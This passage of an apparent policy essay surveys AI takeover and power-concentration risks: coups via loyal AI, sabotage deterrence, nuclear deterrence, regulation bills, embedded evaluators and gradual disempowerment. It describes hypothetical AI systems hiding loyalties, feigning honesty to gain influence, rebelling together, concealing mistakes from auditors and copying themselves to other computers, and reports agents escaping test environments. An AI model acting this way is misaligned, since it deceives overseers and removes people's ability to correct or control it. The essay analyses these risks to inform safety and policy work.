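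Davidson and his co-authors worry about three dangers. AI systems might be loyal to the head of an institution instead of to the institution or the law. Somebody might build an AI with secret loyalties, which appears to serve its users but actually serves someone else. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was much better than everyone else's. Only the last danger requires a large lead. If a president's officials all used ordinary AI systems that were loyal to the president, the president could abuse that loyalty even if the country's AI was no better than any other country's.

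One objection is that software can't do soldiers' physical work, such as patrolling streets. Armies have few robots and are slow to adopt new equipment, so a would-be ruler may need human soldiers for a long time. This is a good reason to expect the danger to arrive later than the best AI models. It is less reassuring about officials, who have often leaked or delayed plans, because their work is mostly reading, writing and deciding, which doesn't require robots.

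Other people will have AI as well. Courts, journalists and opposition parties could use it to notice a plot sooner and organise against it. This would work only if their AI were nearly as good as the plotters' and nobody could cut off their access. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to share their most powerful systems with several independent parts of society.

AI might also refuse illegal orders. Developers could train it to obey the law whoever is giving the orders, which Davidson and his co-authors recommend, and outsiders could check it for hidden loyalties. Such a model might be more dependable than a human official, since nobody could bribe or frighten individual copies. But all the copies come from the same training, so someone who secretly changed the model would change every copy, whereas an army with a hundred disloyal officers still has thousands of others.

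A leader who relied on AI this heavily would be taking a risk. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power. The leader would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use people to supervise it. If the AI handed over power afterwards, that would at least be some evidence that alignment had worked.

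## Could other states and regulators act in time?

A leader whose AI did the work of officials and officers would depend on fewer people at home, but would still have to deal with other countries. A company with the same AI would also have to deal with its own government. Other states can threaten, bargain or attack, and regulators can inspect a company or shut it down. These responses take time, and a sudden jump in capability might leave very little.

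### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states threaten to wreck any project that tries to use AI to dominate the world, so as to deter one another from trying. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

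Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. China has a reason to stop the project before it finishes, because the Americans could lose control of the AI, which would threaten everyone, including China, or keep control and use it against China. The Americans know this, so they either don't try to build it or go slowly enough not to alarm anyone.

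China could start by spying on the developers. Hendrycks and his co-authors think one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone might be enough. China could then blackmail an employee into corrupting the training data, or make the chips fail more often than usual. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the developers might blame bad luck. If this didn't work, China could openly hack the cooling systems or nearby power stations, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

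Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this position, without any treaty, because data centres are easy to damage and very hard to protect. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They want governments to keep data centres vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also want governments to put data centres far from cities and let inspectors check that a site is running ordinary AI services.

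The precedents for sabotaging or attacking a rival's programme are mixed. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in about 2010, but Iran replaced them and had far more a few years later. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite this as evidence that states consider preventive attacks, but the Americans held back and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States could respond with nuclear weapons if another state attacked its data centres.

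### Would a rival notice, and strike in time?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, turns the proposal into claims that people can assess separately ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and gives a rough probability for each claim, assuming the ones before it are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
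| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI down by six months or more.

A capability jump mainly affects the first claim. Delaney expects an intelligence explosion to take months or years, which would give Chinese spies time to notice. An unexpected breakthrough in algorithms could catch China off guard, but Delaney thinks this would be surprising given how steady progress has been. That may well be right, but sabotage would still work best against a gradual lead and worst against a jump. Satellite photographs can show a new data centre and its power lines, but not a better training method running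 on existing chips. If the possibility of surprise halved Delaney's 70%, the overall figure would fall to about 13%.

Even if China's spies described an American project accurately, Chinese officials might not see why it mattered. Delaney notes that doubts about whether language models will lead to superintelligence seem more common among influential people in China than in America.

Rivals also need some idea of what would justify an attack. A nuclear strike is a single, obvious event, but an AI project can grow by a few more chips and a slightly longer training run each month, and no single step would seem worth a war. One possible threshold is the moment when AI starts to improve AI, but companies already use AI in research and use more of it every month.

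Delaney answers that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. China could also show where its limits were by starting with small cyberattacks and waiting for a response. This is a good answer if progress is slow, but after a jump there may be no time for a series of warnings. A government that feared a jump might therefore attack earlier and harder, perhaps on the basis of a rumour.

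The attack would have to come before the model was finished. A trained model is a large file that its owner can copy to another site, so bombing the data centre that produced it might not destroy it. A later attack would still help, because running millions of copies takes many chips, and most of these are in a few places. Delaney mentions that China could also explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States, which would damage the power grid and computers across much of the country and might set AI back by years. Probably nothing short of an attack on cities would be more likely to start a nuclear war.

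A six-month delay could be enough for China to catch up in model quality, since it has recently been only months behind. It would still have far fewer chips to run its models on.

The proposal also requires AI companies to have imperfect security. Delaney suggests that its supporters should not want companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to observe their work and interfere with it. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep their models away from terrorists. It would be difficult to leave a laboratory open to Chinese intelligence while keeping everyone else out. Spies who can corrupt a model can probably steal it too, which might close the gap faster than sabotage would.

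The Americans may not back down. Delaney thinks most of them care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but a president might not want to look weak or might think China was bluffing. China would also have to slow down its own AI, or the attacks would look like an attempt to take the lead.

Even if all this worked, it would protect only the interests of governments that could carry out the threat. China has little reason to sabotage a company just because the company is about to escape American law.

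### Would nuclear deterrence survive an AI lead?

A country that failed to stop a rival's project might still be safe if it had nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this case to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. A state with a second-strike capability can suffer a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one, so even a far more powerful opponent can't safely threaten what that state cares about most, such as its territory or the survival of its government. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has only limited influence over Russia because Russia can always threaten to escalate.

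To remove this protection, an attacker would have to destroy all the other side's weapons at once, cut the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down nearly every missile.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater. Missile launchers that move by road are easier to find. The United States probably already has more satellite pictures than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at spotting vehicles in pictures. But the defender can hide launchers under nets, build decoys or drive faster, none of which requires advanced technology.

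The attacker needs to be almost perfect. Suppose the other side has 200 separate weapons, and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Weapons likely to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

These figures hold only if one failure doesn't make another more likely. But a decoy that fooled the AI once would probably fool it many times, so the outcome is more likely to be either a complete success or a disaster.

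The attacker also can't know which row of the table applies. To be 95% sure of a failure rate below one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, and it can't hold even one trial against the real target without starting a war. It could practise on its own submarines, but they wouldn't use China's tricks. It could also follow Chinese launchers without firing at them, but it couldn't count the ones it had failed to spot.

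Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this and then fire hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons at China. A single mistake could lead to the destruction of several American cities.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack on an enemy's communications may be the most plausible way to prevent nuclear retaliation. But the attacker can't test it on the real target, and governments can prepare for it. Every new British prime minister, for example, writes a letter to the commander of each nuclear submarine, saying what to do if an attack has wiped out the government.

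A fast takeoff weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than other states can adapt. Other states would see a country covering the ocean floor with sensors and could respond, but they might not know if it suddenly became much better at analysing pictures it already had. A sudden improvement in software could therefore leave another country vulnerable for months without its government realising. But the leading country's armed forces would need time to test the new system, rewrite their plans and rehearse an attack in which thousands of steps all had to go right.

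This is a strong case that an AI lead wouldn't quickly let one nuclear power dictate terms to another. But it applies only to the nine states with nuclear weapons and any allies they are willing to protect. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect people inside the leading country, whose government can't use nuclear threats to restrain a domestic company.

Deterrence is also less dependable when the opponent is the AI itself. Rory Svarc observed that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power, and that people may not be able to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are.

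Russia shows that a state can deter a richer and more technologically advanced rival if it can threaten damage the rival won't accept. Nuclear weapons pose such a threat to any government that wants to keep its cities. A state could therefore probably still deter another state that had superintelligence, as long as people were in charge of it. But a superintelligence itself might care only about its chips and power stations, and might not care much about those once it had spares somewhere safe. Attacking them with nuclear weapons would also kill people.

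### Why a race could be self-defeating

Some people conclude that their own country should build superintelligence before anyone else does. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls this the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the first country with superintelligence to be able to disarm its rivals easily and stay ahead for good. According to the paper, people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity mostly agree with these supporters about how fast and how far AI will advance, and differ mainly on whether anyone could control it.

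*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments know this. But a rival government that knows it is about to become defenceless has a strong reason to attack first. The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then they wouldn't be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project that size is very hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they thought they could win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

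Spying leaves the leading country worse off whether it succeeds or fails. If China can steal American AI research, the United States has spent money on a lead it doesn't have, but if China can't steal it, China has a stronger reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman see two more dangers in winning the race. The first is losing control of the AI, because only extremely fast progress would put one country so far ahead, and fast progress leaves the least time to learn how to control it. The second is that an AI that could defeat any foreign army would also give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, so the United States might lose the democracy it was trying to defend.

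In one example of how a government might still choose to race, American officials believe there is a 10% chance that they will lose control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of their own, they build one. But if an agreement with inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, they would do better to hold back.

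Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back provided the other does too. In their example, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, then

value of holding back = 10p

value of racing = 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1

Holding back is better when p is more than 1/9, or about 11%, so inspections could be quite poor and still be good enough.

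This result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a country expected 9 from racing alone, it would hold back only if it were at least 50% confident that the other side was doing the same. If it expected more than 10, it would race whatever the other side did. A president who is sure that American engineers can control a superintelligence will put a high value on getting one first. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already doubt that anyone can control it.

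Katzke and Futerman are probably too optimistic about inspections. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. But in 2026 the companies with the largest data centres sell their best models to the public and also use AI to do research. An inspector could count the chips in a building without learning whether they were being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspections would be harder if better algorithms reduced the number of chips a project needed. That kind of improvement could also cause a sudden jump in capability.

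### Rules for models that nobody outside has seen

If the law allows inspections, a government can find out what AI companies in its country are doing without spying on them. But many safety rules apply only when a company sells a product. A new AI model could be useful to its developer months before it goes on sale, especially if the developer uses it to build the next one. If a jump in capability happens during those months, rules that apply at release come too late.

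According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Department could block the release of a dangerous model. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require a company to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into its models. CAISI could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

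On 4 December 2026 the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Two rival bills would both leave model testing to independent organisations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say is close to what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

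Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. In the earlier example of a strong feedback loop, AI software doubled in efficiency five times in about 17 months. But the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. In a real jump, this might be the most useful part of the law, though someone would still have to tell the Secretary in time.

A limit on the growth of capabilities also requires a way to measure them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an earlier federal proposal because nobody has agreed on how to test for recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The proposal left CAISI to work out the tests later with the companies. The paper mentions a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and says officials had still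 not settled which incidents counted four years later.

Chips and electricity are much easier to measure than capabilities. But a jump that came from a new idea would give a company far more capability from the same chips, so limiting chips and electricity wouldn't stop it. A limit might make such ideas rarer, because the company could run fewer experiments.

### A waiting period

SB 27, a bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California in December 2026, would deal more directly with AI that improves AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers could spend on research into advanced AI. It would also make them wait a set time before using a new model for that research, though they could test the model, sell it to customers and use it for safety work in the meantime.

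A waiting period would be most effective against a strong feedback loop. In the earlier example, ten doublings of software efficiency took 20 months. Suppose each doubling comes from a new model, and the company has to wait three months before using that model to develop the next. The nine waits would add 27 months, so the ten doublings would take almost four years. The actual delay would be shorter, because older models could keep working during each wait. But the company could no longer go through several generations of AI in a few weeks.

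Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and helped to advise one of its sponsors, but they found large gaps in it. It exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 calculations. A newly trained small model may already be better than the older, larger ones that the law would allow, so a company could do its research with small models and hardly slow down. It could also leave the research to a start-up that the law didn't cover. The limits would begin in April 2027, but the companies' figures wouldn't need an independent check until October 2028. The bill doesn't yet specify how long the wait would be or what share of computing power companies could use. Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that it could gain a year or so.

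The usual objection to slowing American companies is that China would win. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that China would slow down too, since its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This is true of whatever China borrows from American companies, but a Chinese company that made its own breakthrough would not slow down.

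### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders can already see unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

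These arrangements fill an important gap, because an evaluator who saw each new model as it arrived could give a warning months before its release. But METR can only write a report, whereas government bank examiners have legal authority and their agency can order a bank to stop what it is doing. Anthropic also removed important evidence from METR's October report. In a fast takeoff, even a short delay in publishing could make a warning useless.

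The companies also chose to let the evaluators in and could presumably ask them to leave. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They want Congress to make independent audits compulsory. The White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

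Companies also try to influence the rules. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic published its agreement with METR the day before.

### The European research exemption

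The European Union's AI Act is in force, but it may not apply to a model before release. Since August 2026 the Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

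Both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption meant the law did not cover such tests. The Act defines real-world testing as testing an AI system for its intended purpose. The break-ins may therefore not count as real-world testing, even though they clearly happened outside the laboratory, because presumably nobody intended them. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

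If the lawyers are right, a company could go through an entire intelligence explosion before the Act applied to it, as long as it released nothing. If they are wrong, the Commission could at least demand information. But a ban on sales wouldn't affect a model the company wasn't selling, and a fine of 3% would matter little to a company that expected to become more powerful than the governments trying to collect it.

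The American government has much more direct power over these companies. It can send officers into their offices and cut off the electricity to their data centres, even without an agreed test for superintelligence. But it may not want to, because a president who believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would have a strong reason to let the company continue, or to take it over.

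## Could the constraints fail without a jump?

A government that expects AI to make its country rich may let the technology spread even where the government could stop it. If thousands of companies, ministries and armies make the same choice over many years, people could lose control of their societies without any party getting far ahead of the others. This risk depends on the gap between AI and humans, which can widen without a jump. It differs from Kokotajlo's worry that gradual progress could still let a single project dominate.

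### People stop being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people steer their societies deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because companies and states can't function without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for people's work, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore mostly produce things that people want and can afford.

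AI that did most of the work would end this dependence. A strike would stop very little, and people without wages would have little to spend. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose less money if its citizens were ill or badly educated, and with AI police it would have less to fear from their anger. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. Dependence on other people would fail first as a constraint, and law and oversight would weaken later, once people had no way to insist on them.

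The change could begin while most people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with other people who use AI before they compete with AI working alone. Suppose one newspaper's reporters let a chatbot decide what matters in each story, and so write three times as many stories as a rival's reporters. The chatbot's judgment would then shape most of what readers see.

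Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil money and have less need to please taxpayers. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, uses the same comparison to argue for passing the tax early, while governments still need their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their arguments. Saudi Arabia fits well, since most of its citizens live comfortably but can't vote out their rulers. Norway found oil in 1969 and stayed a democracy, so a government that needs taxpayers less doesn't necessarily stop listening to them. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals and army, and a state with enough AI might not.

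Sharing out AI's profits would keep people fed, but it could make the political problem worse, because living on state payments shifts power from citizens to the state.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how oversight could fail while everything seems to be improving, which he calls "going out with a whimper". He points out that AI is especially good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, because it can try many methods and keep whatever raises the score. A police force, for example, wants less crime but measures reported crime. AI could lower that number by preventing burglaries or by discouraging victims from reporting them. Christiano expects people to correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures, until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand and they need more AI, trained on more measures, to correct it.

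*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. It notes that dependence doesn't always lead to permanent disempowerment. People depend completely on electricity, for example, but power companies don't rule them. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people's influence would shrink, but their claim that the loss would be irreversible is weaker, because it relies mainly on AI police and armies being able to stop any revolt.

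### Many AI systems turn on people together

In the second part of Christiano's essay, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because doing what its trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. If the trainers then favour systems that seem honest, a dishonest system's best strategy is to seem honest. People would need other AI systems to check it, but those would come from the same kind of training.

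In one scenario, AI systems behave well for years and earn their owners money. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack disrupts the world so badly that people could no longer recover if the AI systems stopped cooperating. A few systems start to seize resources or ignore orders, which makes the crisis worse, and others follow. No single system is dominant, and they don't need a secret plan. Customers in a bank run also act without conspiring, because each sees others withdrawing money and fears the bank will soon have none left.

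Coalitions and competition can't restrain a rebellious AI if its rivals rebel at the same time. Suppose a country has ten vital services, each run by a different AI, and can cope if any two fail. If each AI has a 1% chance of failing in a crisis, independently of the others, the chance that three or more fail is about one in 9,000. If all ten are copies of one model and fail together, the chance rises to one in 100.

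A weakness of the story is that the systems might have different goals. Some could side with people in return for a secure position, as the Tlaxcalans sided with Cortés. But people would then depend on AI allies they couldn't control.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people couldn't simply reverse course. He imagined a society that had handed its work to 100 billion AI "employees". It would have no other way to get the work done, and nearly everyone doing anything would be an AI that didn't want the change reversed.

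*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) argues that steady progress and commercial pressure will probably bring society to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and authority for one fault to cause a loss of control. The fault could be an ordinary malfunction, so the danger would remain even if every AI had the right goals. The argument is theoretical and gives no probabilities. The paper recommends that organisations limit each AI's access, as Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest, and prepare emergency plans in advance.

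### Competition that nobody can leave

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a disaster that no single person or AI causes. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and those that rely on it most outcompete the rest. Highly automated builders, power companies and factories begin to trade mainly with one another. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies that leave auditors little to inspect. Over time, these companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

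Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or become unimportant. All the versions show what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, because the others keep going if the person in front stops to tie a shoelace.

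In this scenario, competition still keeps any company from overcharging its customers or ruling the others. But it also puts companies that slow down to keep people in control at a disadvantage. Suppose these careful companies grow by 10% a year and fully automated ones by 30%. If the automated companies start with a tenth of the market, they will have about three-quarters of it after twenty years, even if none of the careful companies changes its policy. Law fails too, because American antitrust law focuses mainly on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting more and more cheap goods.

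Deterrence could go wrong in a similar way. Critch imagines two countries that each use AI to detect attacks and automatically retaliate with full force. One false alarm starts a war that kills everybody. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't help if their orders are to retaliate whenever the AI reports an attack.

One reader of Critch's post objected that real markets are much less efficient than Critch assumes. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, the reader argued, and customers may turn against firms that replace all their workers. Another reader thought that the main danger is AI systems with bad goals, and that Critch's focus on competition distracts from it. On this view, if every company's AI did what its owners wanted, the owners would surely tell it to stop before the oxygen ran out.

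Companies would want to stop, but one that stopped alone would lose its business to the others. They would need an agreement, and people have sometimes reached one. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, thirteen years after chemists first warned about them. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals at a reasonable cost, but an economy that ran on AI might have no affordable substitute for it.

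### Harms that add up

The constraints can fail without anyone gaining power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with one that builds up from smaller harms. In the second case, each harm leaves institutions a little less able to cope with the next, until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust the news and one another. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

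Here law and oversight fail because the institutions behind them stop working. A hospital can usually survive a power cut by running its generator for two days, but it may not if hackers have also stopped fuel deliveries, rioters have blocked the roads and half the staff believe a fake message telling them to stay home.

Bales (2025) makes a similar case in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assuming that no party dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow and that no AI has limitless ambitions. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study.

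Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. But people had vaccines within a year, and most economies recovered. The pandemic is much stronger evidence that harm spreads quickly than that the world couldn't recover from it. Of the dangers that need no jump, this kind of spreading harm seems the most likely to cause serious damage, but the least likely to cause permanent damage.

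### Would warnings be enough?

All these stories take years, and the main reply is that people would use that time to notice small failures, learn from them by trial and error, and change their laws before large failures came. Garfinkel made this point about safety problems in general.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the most direct criticism of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh. Jedlička says their scenarios include how harms reinforce one another but leave out how people push back. For example, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers won rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries will also react differently, so a worldwide slide in one direction is unlikely. Jedlička even expects that fear of superintelligence could cause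 an upheaval, a "social singularity", large enough to redirect AI before superintelligence arrives.

This is a fair criticism, and Jedlička admits that success isn't guaranteed. The textile workers lost. The writers did better because the studios still needed them, and a strike has little effect when nobody needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before the harm is obvious to everyone. Countries that resist alone may also fall behind economically and militarily, as Christiano warns.

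Early warnings could also fail because, as Shah pointed out, a visible fault may still be hard to fix. In the discussion of Adamczewski's essay, one participant imagined years or even decades of worsening accidents, with people arguing bitterly after each one about what to do. Some countries would ban the research, while others would speed it up in the hope that smarter AI would help solve the problem. The participant was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but was less sure about anything faster.

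A flawed system can also be too useful to give up. Car crashes kill more than a million people a year, and almost nobody proposes to ban cars. If an AI sometimes lied but halved the cost of running a hospital, many people would defend it, including patients.

Good engineering may even remove some of the warnings. Christiano notes that if people are quick to fix small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to make expensive changes. Wages could also give governments false reassurance. In a simple model used by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do everything. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that officials will keep rushing to help visibly collapsing industries, while people's role in the economy shrinks too slowly to get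 their attention.

The break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI agents were a warning of this kind. Politicians and regulators have been paying attention, and Congress has several bills to consider, but both companies still sell AI agents. Both sides of this argument would predict roughly this outcome.

### The same AI, suddenly or over ten years

Suppose an AI helps to run hospitals, power stations and government offices. Its makers trained it on the ratings supervisors gave its work, and its real goal is to get high ratings. It hides its mistakes whenever it expects to get away with it. The final version of the AI is the same in both cases below, and the numbers are invented.

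| | Hidden mistakes that auditors catch | Vital work that the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 5% |
| Just after a jump | 10% | 5% |
| Five years into a gradual change | 50% | 45% |
| Ten years into a gradual change | 10% | 90% |

If the final version arrives in a jump, earlier versions have told only clumsy lies, which auditors usually caught. The new one passes its tests, and neither rival companies nor the courts have an AI good enough to check it. But people still do 95% of the vital work, so if an engineer discovers the problem in the first few weeks, the company can switch the AI off with little disruption to hospitals. However, nobody has much reason to look, and the AI can use those weeks to copy itself to other computers. The most useful precautions are ones that people took beforehand, such as putting independent evaluators inside the company, enforcing a waiting period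 and starting every new model on small jobs.

If the same AI develops over ten years, people have many more options. In the first year, auditors find that it faked a safety check at a hospital. The hospital can sue, its insurer can raise the premium, and a rival can offer a more honest product. Researchers can test new training methods on a version that is still bad at lying. Voters have two or three general elections to demand stricter rules, and governments can pay for enough doctors and engineers to run essential services without AI.

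They also have more chances to fool themselves. Suppose the AI hides 1,000 mistakes every year. Auditors find 900 in the first year and 500 in the fifth, so the minister announces that the problem has nearly halved. But the auditors would also have found 500 if they still caught 90% of the mistakes and the AI had cut its total to about 556. To find out which had happened, they could redo a random sample of the work, for example by having doctors re-examine 200 patients without the AI's notes. This requires doctors who can still work without the AI.

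By the tenth year of gradual change, switching the AI off would stop 90% of the vital work, so people might decide to keep it running even if they knew everything. After a jump, they could still manage without the AI but wouldn't know that they should. Gradual change is still much safer, because for about the first five years people have both the evidence and the ability to act on it. But five years is a short time for politics, and the agreement on the ozone layer took more than ten.

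### If jumps are unlikely

No single party wins in the scenarios that Christiano, Critch and Kasirzadeh describe, so these scenarios don't resolve the doubts about one party escaping everyone else's constraints. They do support the broader claim that people could lose control of their future.

Sudden and gradual catastrophes also call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh would handle a sudden one with central controls on advanced AI, much like those on nuclear weapons, and a gradual one with many separate bodies that monitor their own sectors and share what they find. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that much of the work on gradual risks has to happen outside AI companies, by managing how society uses AI and making sure that people can meet their basic needs. For example, inspecting AI laboratories would not reveal that a country's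 last experienced tax officials had retired.

Christiano thinks his scenarios get worse as progress gets faster, and that in a fast enough takeoff the same problems would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world. Evidence that progress was slow as well as smooth would therefore lower the estimated risk of gradual failure too. Current measurements show mostly smooth but very fast progress.

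As an invented example, suppose a jump has a 20% chance of happening and would have a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, while gradual progress would have a 10% chance. The total risk is 10% from jumps plus 8% from gradual progress, or 18%. If new evidence cuts the chance of a jump to 5%, the risk from jumps falls to 2.5%. The risk from gradual progress rises to 9.5%, because gradual progress is now more likely, and the total is 12%. The risk from jumps has fallen by three-quarters, but the total risk has fallen by only a third.
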